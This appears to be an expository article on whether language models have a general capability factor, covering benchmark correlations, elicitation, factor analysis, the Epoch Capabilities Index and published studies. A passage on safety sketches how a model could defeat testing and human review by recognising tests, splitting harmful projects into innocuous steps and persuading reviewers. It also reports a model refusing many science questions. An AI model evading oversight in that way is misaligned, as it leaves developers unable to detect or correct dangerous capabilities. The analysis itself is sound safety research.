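# The general capability factor in language models, and whether eliciting one ability lifts the others

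## Benchmarks, elicitation and the three abilities in question

A large language model is a program that learns to predict what comes next from a great deal of text, and can then answer questions, write code or work through tasks on a computer. Developers and outside evaluators compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for marking the results. Models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on most others. Researchers often summarise this pattern as a general factor, a single dimension estimated from the scores that correlates positively with every benchmark. The pattern alone doesn't establish that the factor is one underlying ability, or that strengthening it would strengthen everything else.

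The general factor comes from comparing many models, so it may not predict what happens when a developer changes only one. Suppose a developer wants an existing model to do better at long tasks, such as moving a company's records from one database to another over two days. The developer gives the model a place to keep notes and a way to retry failed steps, or trains it further on examples of long tasks that went well, and the model then finishes more of them. Co-elicitation is the idea that one step of this kind raises several different abilities of the same model at once, so the model's persuasiveness and self-knowledge would improve too. That inference looks reasonable if a single ability lies behind all the scores.

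### Scores and correlations

A benchmark score is usually the percentage of tasks that a model gets right. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes competence, which is having an ability, from performance, which is displaying it successfully. A score measures performance, so it depends on the set-up as well as the model. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, 120 problems from the AIME, an American school mathematics competition, and collected sixteen answers to each. On average, 10% of the answers were right, but the model got at least one right answer on 30% of the problems. Both are fair scores, so anyone comparing two models has to check that their scores are of the same kind.

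A score matrix is a table of such scores, with models as rows and benchmarks as columns. The small matrix below uses results from Zhang and colleagues, who tested models before and after reinforcement learning. This training rewarded the models for reaching the correct final answer. MATH-500 is an easier set of 500 problems. Each entry is the percentage of single attempts that were correct.

| Model | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
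|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before | 71.1 | 12.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, before | 76.0 | 20.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, after | 84.4 | 23.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, after | 89.3 | 26.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, before | 46.2 | – |
| Llama-3.2-3B, after | 59.3 | – |

The Llama rows have gaps because the experiment ran those models only on MATH-500. Larger matrices also have gaps, since nobody runs every model on every benchmark.

The correlation between two benchmarks across models measures whether the models that stand above average on one also stand above average on the other. With $x_i$ and $y_i$ as model $i$'s scores on the two benchmarks, and bars for the averages, it is

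$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2 \, \sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

and it runs from −1 to 1. Take the four Qwen rows. The first is 9.1 points below the group's average on MATH-500 and 8.1 below on AIME 2024, so it adds a positive product to the top line. The last is 9.1 above and 6.1 above, which adds another. The middle two also fall on the same side of average both times, and $r$ comes to 0.96.

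That correlation does little more than illustrate the arithmetic, because it comes from only four rows of data and both tests cover mathematics. A correlation also doesn't measure how high the scores are. The strongest model gets 89% on one test and 27% on the other, and $r$ would be the same if every AIME score were ten points lower.

The rows also differ for two separate reasons. Going from 4B to 8B replaces one model with a larger one (the figures are billions of parameters, the numbers inside the model that training adjusts), while going from "before" to "after" changes a single model. The correlation combines both kinds of difference, and larger matrices can leave out much of the second. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, an analysis by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, draws on an index of thirty-nine benchmarks. When a model has several reasoning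 settings, the analysis merges them into one row and keeps the best score. This is sensible for ranking models, but it discards some of the variation that the developer with the new scaffold would want to look at.

### What counts as elicitation

Pretraining is the first and traditionally most expensive stage of making a language model, in which the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. Post-training is any training that follows, such as instruction tuning on examples of good answers, or reinforcement learning. Both change the model's parameters. Prompting changes only the input text, for example by adding a few solved problems or asking the model to think step by step. A scaffold is software around the model that gives it tools, memory or repeated attempts.

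Inference-time computation is the work a model does while answering. A developer can increase it by letting the model reason longer, or by generating many answers and picking one. The amount varies a lot. *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, a profile of an Anthropic model by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, reports that the model produced 275 million tokens (words or pieces of words) on the firm's set of benchmarks, against a median of 72.8 million. Scaffolds also often increase this computation, because a program that makes a model retry its work makes it write more.

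Elicitation means getting more performance out of a model that already exists. Prompting, scaffolding and extra inference-time computation all count, but pretraining a new model does not. Post-training counts when it costs little compared with the original training. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) estimated in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* that fine-tuning (a short further round of training) typically costs less than 1% as much as the original training. Most of the enhancements they surveyed improved a benchmark score by more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have. Those figures are three years old, and reinforcement learning has since become a standard stage in training reasoning models, so "post-training" now covers a wider range of effort.

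METR (2024), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, advises evaluators to do a fair amount of elicitation before they trust a low score, and then to sort the remaining failures by type. Some failures are spurious, such as when the scaffold cuts off the instructions or the model says it cannot use the internet when it can. Fixing one of these helps on nearly every kind of task. Other failures are real, such as reasoning wrongly about a tricky technical concept, and have no obvious fix. A third type involves trade-offs, where a fix helps on some tasks and hurts on others. For example, a model that checks every step carefully may run out of its token budget. METR based these categories on informed guesswork and had not tested them. The distinction is still useful because fixing a broken prompt could raise many scores at once without improving any underlying ability.

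Cost only roughly separates elicitation from new training. People usually want to know whether the model already had the ability, and researchers disagree about that, especially for reinforcement learning. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) holds that pretrained models already have strong abilities and that post-training adds little. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) also cites evidence that reinforcement learning adds no new knowledge or reasoning and only pushes a model towards a narrow set of correct answers.

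Zhang and colleagues regard the matter as unsettled, and their experiments support both sides. Reinforcement learning took Qwen3-4B-Base from 10.0% to 19.3% on the 120 AIME problems. When they forced the original model to begin each answer with "Alright", as the trained model usually does, it recovered 35% of that gain, which suggests that the gain was not all new mathematical ability. They recovered 90.5% of the gain by letting the original model write and inserting the trained model's top token only where the two models' top tokens differed, about 4% of the time. But sharpening the original model's token probabilities, without using the trained model, brought no gain beyond always taking its most likely token. At the points of disagreement, the original model's top token also helped much less than the trained model's, so training seems to have contributed something to those few choices.

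Another approach is to measure how much the training had to supply. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that a model with a hidden ability and a model without it can start from the same score and both improve with training, so scores alone do not separate eliciting from teaching. Their measure goes through the training examples in order and adds up how much worse the model did on each one, at first sight, than the finished model does on fresh examples:

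$$\mathrm{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i) - L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)\right]$$

Here $\ell$ is the prediction error on example $i$ before the model has trained on it, and $L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$ is the finished model's average error on new material. If the error drops after a few examples, the total stays small, and the ability was probably there already. *Bits That Count* applies the measure to real models and reports that elicitation takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to half of what full fine-tuning achieves.

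The formula assumes a supply of examples with known right answers for the model to predict, so it does not carry over directly to reinforcement learning, where the disagreement is sharpest. For now, a claim that "post-training" raised several abilities at once means little unless it includes the amount and kind of training.

### Planning, persuasion and self-modelling

Planning is the ability to find a sequence of actions that leads from a given situation to a goal, taking into account how each action changes what is possible afterwards. In the database example, the model has to copy the records before it switches off the old system. A planning test can state the rules, the starting point and the goal, and a program can check whether the proposed plan works. Long tasks also require the model to know the subject, keep track of what it has done and notice its mistakes, so a scaffold with a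 notebook might well raise success on long tasks without improving planning.

Persuasion is the ability to change what people believe or do by communicating with them. Tests of persuasion have no answer key, so an evaluator typically asks people for their views before and after they talk with the model, and compares any change with the change in a group that did something else.

Self-modelling is a model's ability to represent facts about itself: what it is, what it can do, how it will behave and what situation it is in. *Me, Myself, and AI* (Laine, Chughtai et al., 2024) calls much the same ability situational awareness and tests it with more than 13,000 questions in seven categories. Some questions require a model to recognise its own writing, and others require it to predict its own behaviour or work out whether a prompt comes from a test or real use. All of these have checkable answers,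 and a model could do well on them whether or not it is conscious.

The three abilities overlap somewhat. Laine and colleagues argue that situational awareness makes a model better at planning and acting on its own, which seems right, since a good plan has to account for what the planner can do. Persuading someone over several weeks of conversation also takes planning. These overlaps would make the abilities rise and fall together to some extent even if there were no general factor, so evidence for co-elicitation has to show a stronger link than the overlaps alone would produce.

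### What a model can do and what it tends to do

An ability is what a model can do. A propensity, as *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) defines it informally, is what a system tends to do. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, turn the distinction into mathematics. For an ability they use a standard formula from the theory of testing, in which the chance of success on a task is

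$$P = \sigma\big(a(\theta - b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $\theta$ is the model's ability, $b$ is the task's difficulty and $a$ sets how sharply success rises once ability passes difficulty. More ability never hurts. For a propensity they multiply two such curves, one rising and one falling, so that success is likely only while $\theta$ lies inside a band.

Their example is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. These are worth $10, $15 and $5 on average, so the second is the best choice. A reckless model takes the chance of $500 and an overcautious one takes the certain $10, even if both can calculate these averages.

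Benchmark scores depend on both what a model can do and what it does when tested. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes tests by the firm Vals AI on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused many of them. It scored 93.18% when a second Anthropic model retried the refused questions, and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. Neither figure measures exactly what Fable 5 can do, since the second model supplied some of the correct answers behind the higher score. In November 2026 Anthropic released a single underlying model under two names. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the Fable version has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, and organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for access to Mythos.

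Persuasion is especially exposed to this problem. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues note that a system with strong communication skills but little tendency to manipulate is less likely to succeed at persuasion tasks. Self-modelling has a related problem. Developers train assistants to introduce themselves as language models, so this introduction is weak evidence that a model knows what it is. Post-training that only made a model more willing to try could raise its scores on all three abilities, which would look very much like co-elicitation.

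### Why joint arrival matters for safety methods

AI companies' safety policies depend on some warning of dangerous capabilities. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, companies commit to testing whether a model is approaching certain thresholds, such as being able to help develop biological weapons, and prescribe stronger protections if it is.

A safety method may work as long as a model lacks at least one of the three abilities. For example, a company might test a model before release and afterwards have staff approve its larger actions. To defeat this, a model would have to recognise the tests and behave well in them, split its project into steps that each look harmless, and persuade any reviewer who had doubts. A model that could do only two of these would probably get caught. If the abilities arrive one at a time, the company can see the first appear,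 and perhaps the second, while the method still works, and use the time to build a replacement. If they arrive together, the last tests before the method fails may find none of them.

Elicitation makes the timing worse because it can improve without a new model. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) observe in *The Elicitation Game* that hidden abilities have been discovered in numerous cases, sometimes long after a model's release. A user with a better scaffold could elicit such abilities before the developer's next scheduled test. An example protocol from METR (2024) therefore adds a safety margin for abilities that further enhancement could unlock, and Davidson and colleagues propose a similar buffer. The size of the margin should depend on whether one cheap improvement raises one ability or all three.

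If the abilities rise together, the company can use the planning score as some warning about persuasion. This would help because a program can mark a planning test overnight, whereas a persuasion study needs human participants and much more time. Otherwise, the company has to test each ability separately and repeat the tests after every new scaffold.

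## What a general factor is and how it is computed

### Spearman's schoolchildren

Psychologists first described a general factor in people. Spearman (1904), in *General Intelligence*, studied a small preparatory school with 33 pupils. He compared their standing in four school subjects with their musical ability and with how finely they could tell two notes apart. The correlations were:

| | Classics | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch |
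|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.83 | | | | |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | | | |
| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | | |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

All the correlations are positive, a pattern researchers call a positive manifold. Some could have been negative, since students who spend more time on Latin have less time for mathematics. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) applies the same definition to language models, and also requires at least five models to have scores on both benchmarks in each pair.

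Spearman concluded that dissimilar subjects correlate only because they all draw, to different degrees, on one common function or group of functions. He had a way of checking this. Take two groups of tests, A and B, and divide the average correlation between the groups by the correlations inside them:

$$\frac{\bar r_{AB}}{\sqrt{\bar r_{AA}\,\bar r_{BB}}}$$

If the A tests have the same thing in common as the B tests, the result should be about 1. Spearman tested the formula on target shooting, in which a man and a woman fired repeatedly at the same series of numbered bands. The man's rounds correlated with each other at 0.74, the woman's at 0.36, and his with hers at 0.52. Dividing 0.52 by √(0.74 × 0.36) gives almost exactly 1, so the formula worked even though the shooting was poor.

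Across twelve pairs of groups of mental tests, Spearman got an average of 1.00. The value fell below 1.00 when he made the groups very narrow. Two Latin exercises correlated with two French exercises at 0.59, while the Latin pair correlated at 0.66 and the French pair at 0.71, which gives 0.86. Each language therefore had its own specific factor, a dimension that only some of the tests share once the general factor is removed.

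### The one-factor equation

Write $x_{ik}$ for the score of model $i$ on benchmark $k$. The one-factor model splits it into three parts:

$$x_{ik} = \mu_k + \lambda_k g_i + s_{ik}$$

Here $\mu_k$ is the average score on benchmark $k$, so it is high for easy benchmarks. Model $i$'s position on the general factor is $g_i$. It has no natural unit, so researchers usually set its average to 0 and its standard deviation to 1. The loading $\lambda_k$ is how many points the expected score on benchmark $k$ rises when $g_i$ rises by one standard deviation. The residual $s_{ik}$ is the part of the score that the general factor does not predict. It could come from a particular strength in the subject, a badly worded prompt or luck.

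Suppose models average 50% on a law benchmark whose loading on the general factor is 15 points. A model one standard deviation above average on that factor should score 65%. If it scores 60%, its residual is −5 points. If scores on this benchmark have a standard deviation of 20 points, the standardised loading is 15/20, or 0.75, which is also the correlation between the benchmark and the factor.

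The equation would fit any data at all without a further assumption about the residuals, which is that they are uncorrelated with $g$ and with each other. A model that does better than expected on law must have no tendency to do better than expected on medicine. With standardised scores, the correlation between benchmarks $k$ and $l$ is then just the product of their loadings:

$$r_{kl} = \lambda_k \lambda_l$$

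A single factor with all-positive loadings makes every correlation positive, a pattern called a positive manifold. But a positive manifold doesn't prove that a single factor produced it, because several overlapping abilities can produce the same pattern, as can processes that involve no general ability.

### Two examples worked by hand

Researchers often estimate the general factor with principal component analysis. They standardise the scores on each benchmark to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, then find the weighted sum of scores with the largest variance, with the squared weights adding up to 1. That sum is the first principal component, and its variance is the largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix. Each later component has the largest variance of any such sum that is uncorrelated with all the earlier components. The eigenvalues add up to the number of benchmarks, so dividing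 an eigenvalue by that number gives the component's share of the total variance.

Take four benchmarks that all correlate at 0.7. They are interchangeable, so each gets the same weight, ½. The variance of the weighted sum is then a quarter of the total of all sixteen entries in the correlation table, which are four 1s and twelve 0.7s:

$$e_1 = \tfrac14\,(4 + 12 \times 0.7) = 3.1$$

The first component takes 3.1/4, or 77.5%, of the variance. The other three eigenvalues are 0.3 each.

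Now suppose that two of the benchmarks test coding and two test law. Benchmarks on the same subject correlate at 0.8, and benchmarks on different subjects at 0.6. The weights for the first component are again ½ each. The second component contrasts the subjects, with weights of ½ for coding and −½ for law:

$$e_1 = \tfrac14\,(4 + 4 \times 0.8 + 8 \times 0.6) = 3.0$$
$$e_2 = \tfrac14\,(4 + 4 \times 0.8 - 8 \times 0.6) = 0.6$$

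The last two eigenvalues, 0.2 each, come from differences between benchmarks on the same subject. The first component still accounts for 75% of the variance, barely less than before, although these models differ in more than one ability. Exactly these correlations would arise if each score got 60% of its variance from a general ability, 20% from an ability specific to coding or to law, and 20% from a residual of its own. So a large first share doesn't prove that there is only one ability. Here it also overstates the general ability's contribution, because only 60 of the 75 percentage points come from that ability, while 10 come from the two subject abilities and 5 from the residuals.

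Spearman's check does catch the difference. It gives 0.6/√(0.8 × 0.8), or 0.75, where a single ability would give 1. (The match with the 75% share is a coincidence.)

The choice of benchmarks also affects the result. If a third coding benchmark replaces one of the law benchmarks, with the same correlations as before, the first component's share rises to 78%. The loadings, which were all 0.87, become 0.91 for each coding benchmark and 0.78 for the remaining law benchmark. The general factor has moved towards coding, although the models are the same. The same calculation on Spearman's table gives a first eigenvalue of about 4.1 out of 6, or 68%, with loadings from 0.94 for classics down to 0.72 for music. Four of his six measures were school subjects, so they probably pulled the factor towards schoolwork.

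### Components, factors and bifactor models

Factor analysis starts from the same correlations but gives each benchmark its own residual variance. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, points out that principal component analysis amounts to a factor model with no error term. If an odd answer format on one benchmark lowers some models' scores, principal component analysis has to count the effect as part of their estimated abilities, whereas factor analysis can assign it to that benchmark's residual variance.

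In the example where every correlation is 0.7, factor analysis gives each benchmark a loading of √0.7, or 0.84, and the factor accounts for 70% of the variance. The principal component has loadings of 0.88 and accounts for 77.5%, because it includes some residual variance. With twenty benchmarks instead of four, the component would account for 71.5%, so the two methods differ most on small sets. Papers also differ in what they call a loading. Krakauer uses the component's weights, which would be 0.5 each in this example. Multiplying them by the square root of the eigenvalue gives 0.88, the correlation between each benchmark and the component.

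In exploratory factor analysis, the researcher chooses the number of factors and lets every benchmark load on all of them. With two or more factors, many sets of loadings fit equally well, and researchers usually prefer one in which each benchmark loads mainly on a single factor. In confirmatory factor analysis, the researcher sets some loadings to zero beforehand, such as those of coding benchmarks on a law factor, and then tests whether the model can still reproduce the observed correlations.

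*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compares six structures of this kind. The table shows four of them, with the values each would need to fit the coding and law example. In the equations, $f$ is a factor for one subject and $\delta$ is the part of $f$ that general ability does not explain.

| Structure | Standardised score | Fit to the coding and law example |
|---|---|---|
| One factor | $\lambda g + s$ | Fails: predicts about 0.67 for every pair |
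| Correlated factors | $\lambda f + s$ | Exact: loadings 0.89, and the two factors correlate at 0.75 |
| Second-order | $\lambda f + s$, with $f = \gamma g + \delta$ | Exact: $\lambda$ = 0.89, $\gamma$ = 0.87 |
| Bifactor | $\lambda_g g + \lambda_f f + s$ | Exact: $\lambda_g$ = 0.77, $\lambda_f$ = 0.45 |

*The Place of the Bifactor Model in Confirmatory Factor Analysis* explains that each test in a bifactor model has one loading on the general factor and another on the factor for its group. The group factors are uncorrelated with the general factor and, in the usual version, with each other. The model therefore separates what a coding score shares with all the benchmarks from what it shares only with other coding scores. In a second-order model, general ability affects the scores only through abilities in particular subjects, such as coding.

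Three of the four structures fit the example perfectly, including one with no general factor. We therefore cannot tell from these correlations whether a general ability exists alongside coding and law, or whether coding and law are just two correlated abilities. With more subjects, and more benchmarks in each, the structures' predictions would differ, though perhaps only slightly.

### How many factors to keep

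A common rule, which Kaiser proposed in 1960, is to keep every component with an eigenvalue above 1. *Principal Component Analysis versus Factor Analysis* (2021) explains that a standardised benchmark has a variance of 1, so a component with an eigenvalue below 1 accounts for less variation than a single benchmark does.

In small samples, chance alone can push several eigenvalues above 1. Krakauer analysed four models from September 2024 onwards on four benchmarks and reported a second eigenvalue of 1.88. The calculation mixes two versions of the standard deviation, and on the usual scale the figure is 1.41. With only four models, at most three eigenvalues can differ from zero, and they must add up to 4, so they average 1.33 even if the scores are random numbers. Krakauer accordingly treats the second factor as only suggestive.

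Parallel analysis, which Horn introduced in 1965, replaces the fixed threshold with one that depends on the size of the score matrix. In the version that *Exploratory Graph Analysis for Factor Retention* describes, the researcher generates 100 tables of random numbers, each the same size as the score matrix, and calculates their eigenvalues. The researcher keeps the first factor if its eigenvalue is larger than the average first eigenvalue of the random tables or, under a stricter rule, larger than 95% of those first eigenvalues. The researcher then compares the second eigenvalue with the second eigenvalues of the random tables, and so on, stopping at the first factor that fails the test. *Permutation methods for factor analysis and PCA* (2017) describes another version, which shuffles the real scores instead of generating new numbers.

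*Deterministic parallel analysis* (2017) cites a 1986 comparison of five methods in which parallel analysis was consistently accurate, with about 65% of its errors being overestimates of the number of factors. It may be less accurate on leaderboards. Hardy and colleagues note that many entries are fine-tuned, merged or compressed versions of a few base models. Because these entries are related, a leaderboard holds less information than a random table of the same size, whose rows are independent. The threshold will then be too low, and parallel analysis could keep a factor that mostly reflects which models are near copies of each other.

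Both rules can also miss real abilities. In the coding and law example, the models differ in two subject abilities as well as a general one, but both rules would keep only one factor. The second eigenvalue is 0.6, below the cutoff of 1. Random data give a second eigenvalue close to 1 or above it, so parallel analysis would reject the second factor too, and testing more models would not help. A study in which only one eigenvalue passes has ruled out a large second component, but smaller abilities could still matter.

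Other rules for choosing the number of factors often disagree with each other. *semanticfa* (2026), which presents software for analysing questionnaires, applies several of them to one data set. Parallel analysis gives five factors, Kaiser's rule gives six, and a criterion called TEFI gives two.

A more direct test is to hide some of the scores, fit the model to the rest and predict the hidden ones. An extra factor should improve the predictions if it captures a real ability, and will usually make them worse if it only fits noise. Kearns hides a whole benchmark at a time, which tests whether the estimated abilities carry over to a task that wasn't used to estimate them.

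Hardy and colleagues instead predict held-out answers to individual questions. A bifactor model with correlated specific factors fitted the observed correlations best, with a misfit of 0.04 on a standard index, against 0.05 for the version with uncorrelated ones. But when the researchers compared a question that a language model had answered correctly with one it had got wrong, the correlated version gave the correct answer the higher probability only 77% of the time, against 95% for the uncorrelated version. The correlated version was apparently so flexible that it fitted noise. A structure with one independent factor per benchmark and no general factor also reached 95%, despite a worse misfit of 0.09, so the predictions gave almost no evidence for or against a general factor.

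### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Ordinary principal component analysis needs a score in every cell, but real score matrices are mostly empty. Krakauer collected data on 39 models, but only 19 of them had scores on all five core benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) covers 179 models and 38 benchmarks with 1,324 scores, which fill about a fifth of the table. Evaluators rarely run old models on new benchmarks, where the models would score close to zero, or new models on old benchmarks that have become too easy.

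Ho and colleagues developed a way to put all these models on one scale. Epoch AI uses it for the Epoch Capabilities Index, which, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, now covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks. It draws on item response theory, which researchers in education developed partly to compare students who had sat different exams. The expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ follows the same logistic curve, $\sigma$, as the ability formula that Romero-Alvarado and colleagues use:

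$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

Here $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ is its slope. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, with ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4.

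| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at capability 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at capability 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

This is the one-factor equation in another form. If $p$ is the expected score, then

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = -\alpha_b D_b + \alpha_b C_m$$

so the slope acts as the loading, capability acts as $g$, and difficulty helps set the benchmark's average.

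The method can compare models that have no benchmark in common, as long as other results connect them. Suppose an easy, a medium and a hard benchmark all have a slope of 0.1. An old model scores 73% on the easy one and 27% on the medium one. A new model scores 73% on the medium one and 27% on the hard one. With this slope, a model that scores 73% is 10 points above the benchmark's difficulty, and one that scores 27% is 10 points below it. The old model is therefore 10 points below the medium benchmark and the new model 10 points above it, so the new model leads by 20 points. The hard benchmark is 40 points harder than the easy one, though neither model was tested on both. The old model is 30 points below the hard benchmark, so it should score about 5% there.

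In practice, Epoch AI also has to estimate the slopes, and it fits them together with the capabilities and difficulties. Ho and colleagues chose the values that gave the smallest squared errors. The current version uses a Bayesian method, which also gives a range of plausible values for each model. Before fitting, Epoch AI rescales multiple-choice benchmarks so that guessing scores zero. It also requires each model to have at least four scores between 10% and 90%, because scores near the ends of the curve are a poor measure of how far a model's capability is from the benchmark's difficulty.

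The scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty would leave all predicted scores unchanged, and so would doubling them all while halving the slopes. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a single value means little unless it is compared with others.

Using one dimension means assuming that a more capable model has a higher expected score on every benchmark. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this is not true and say they chose a single number for simplicity. When the assumption fails, the error can spread to other benchmarks. In the example above, suppose that the medium benchmark tests coding, the hard one tests mathematics, and the new model is unusually good at coding. Its 20-point lead would then partly reflect its coding ability, and the method would overestimate how hard the mathematics benchmark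 is. Results from more benchmarks reduce this problem because the comparison then depends less on any single score.

The index also depends on which benchmarks go into it. Ho and colleagues say their set probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning, and that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may score low despite being very capable in its own field. It also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) extends the method to four dimensions.

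The calculation gives each model one number even if one number isn't enough to describe its capabilities. To tell whether it is enough, we have to look at the residuals, which are the differences between a model's actual scores and the scores predicted from its number. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems, and that several Claude models scored lower than predicted on GeoBench, which requires models to interpret images. If residuals like these follow the same pattern across many models and benchmarks, they suggest a second dimension.

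## How many dimensions studies of language models find

Since 2023, several groups have applied these methods to language models. All of them found that benchmark scores mostly rise and fall together. But they reported one to three factors, and the largest factor explained 33% to 97% of the variance. Much of this spread comes from differences in calculation and in the choice of models and tests, so the figures are hard to compare directly.

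### The studies of 2023 and 2024

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a large collection of language-model tests. The models were GPT-3 and its contemporaries, with 0.4 to 530 billion parameters. The tasks included answering questions about a passage, summarising news articles and solving mathematics problems, and a few only measured how well a model predicted the next piece of text. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56.

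The Hull method, which balances fit against simplicity, gave three factors. Comprehension accounted for 33% of the variance, language modelling for 31% and reasoning for 17%. Comprehension correlated with reasoning at 0.51 and with language modelling at 0.43, while reasoning and language modelling correlated at only 0.22. With so few models, the fit was poor, at 0.26 on a standard index of misfit where 0.08 or less is usually acceptable. A Bayesian analysis, which works better with small samples, gave much the same three factors, but it moved a few tasks between factors and didn't assign the law-school admission questions to any of them.

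Burnell and colleagues concluded that the abilities of language models are not monolithic. That doesn't rule out a general factor, because the three factors correlate with each other. A second-order general factor would reproduce those correlations exactly, and its loading on comprehension would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.43 \times 0.51}{0.22}} \approx 1.00$$

with 0.51 on reasoning and 0.43 on language modelling. On these numbers the general factor would be practically the same thing as comprehension, though the uncertainty is too large to take that seriously as a finding.

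They also found that instruction-tuned models tended to be higher on the reasoning factor (a correlation of 0.44) and lower on language modelling (−0.50). This is an early hint that post-training may push two abilities in opposite directions, although it comes from comparing different models.

Ilić and Gignac (2024) analyzed many more models on a narrower set of tests in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. They downloaded scores for 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and cut the list to 591 by removing near-duplicates. Nine of their twelve tests came from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on school and university subjects. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, well above the 0.45 to 0.50 typical of cognitive tests in people.

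Ilić and Gignac had expected a general factor above four abilities, namely fluid reasoning, specialised knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics. That model produced negative residual variances, which are impossible. Parallel analysis then suggested a single factor, but one-factor and two-factor models both fitted badly. They settled on a bifactor model with a general factor, an extra factor for knowledge and reading, and three pairs of tests whose residuals could correlate. The general factor in this model accounts for 65.6% of the variance. Because they adjusted the structure until it fitted this data set, the exact percentage deserves less weight than the strong correlations behind it. They also warn that the similarity of the tests may have inflated the general factor.

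The 85% figure that many people quote instead does not describe the 591 models. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) attributes it to an earlier paper by Ilić alone, which used the Open LLM Leaderboard and the leaderboard of GLUE, an older set of language tests.

Ruan and colleagues ran a principal component analysis on the scores of 77 base models (pretrained but not instruction-tuned) from 21 families. The scores covered eight benchmarks, with less than 1% missing. The first component explained nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three explained about 97%. The first was a weighted average of all eight benchmarks, the second emphasised mathematics and coding, and the third was mostly programming. The sample included models trained specially on code, such as StarCoder, which probably made a programming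 dimension easier to see. Within each family, the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of training computation, so much of what it measures is scale.

In *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models*, Holm, Hansen and Nielsen (2024) scored 83 models on eight tasks in Danish, ranging from the official citizenship test to summarizing local news. One principal component explained 75% of the variance, close to what Ruan and colleagues found with a very different, mostly English set of tests.

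### Newer models and harder tests

Most of those tests are now too easy for leading models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed scores published by Artificial Analysis for 156 models on ten harder benchmarks. These cover graduate-level science, competition mathematics, coding, long documents, following instructions and tasks a model carries out as an agent. Parallel analysis kept one factor, which accounted for 75% of the variance. Its loadings ranged from 0.94 on GPQA Diamond to 0.77 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from experts.

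The paper mainly presents a new benchmark adapted from three tests that neuropsychologists use on people. In Raven's matrices, the model finds the missing piece of a pattern. In a memory test, it searches boxes for hidden tokens and loses marks for reopening boxes it should have ruled out. In a card-sorting test, it has to detect changes in the sorting rule. Haznitrama and colleagues did not include these tests in the factor analysis. The combined score on the three tests correlated at 0.86 with the models' average on eleven standard benchmarks (the ten above and one more), but only ten models took the tests, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.5 to 0.97.

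Scores on the image version of the matrices hardly correlated with the benchmark average (0.09). Qwen3-VL-235B, an open model, solved 49% of them, while GPT-5 solved 28%. Haznitrama and colleagues take results like this as evidence that their tests measure abilities beyond the general factor. They may be right, but the interval around 0.09 runs from about −0.6 to 0.7. Models also generally did worse on the image versions of all three tests, so the low correlation could come from differences in how well they read pictures. Finding out whether the tests share the general factor would require giving them to many more models.

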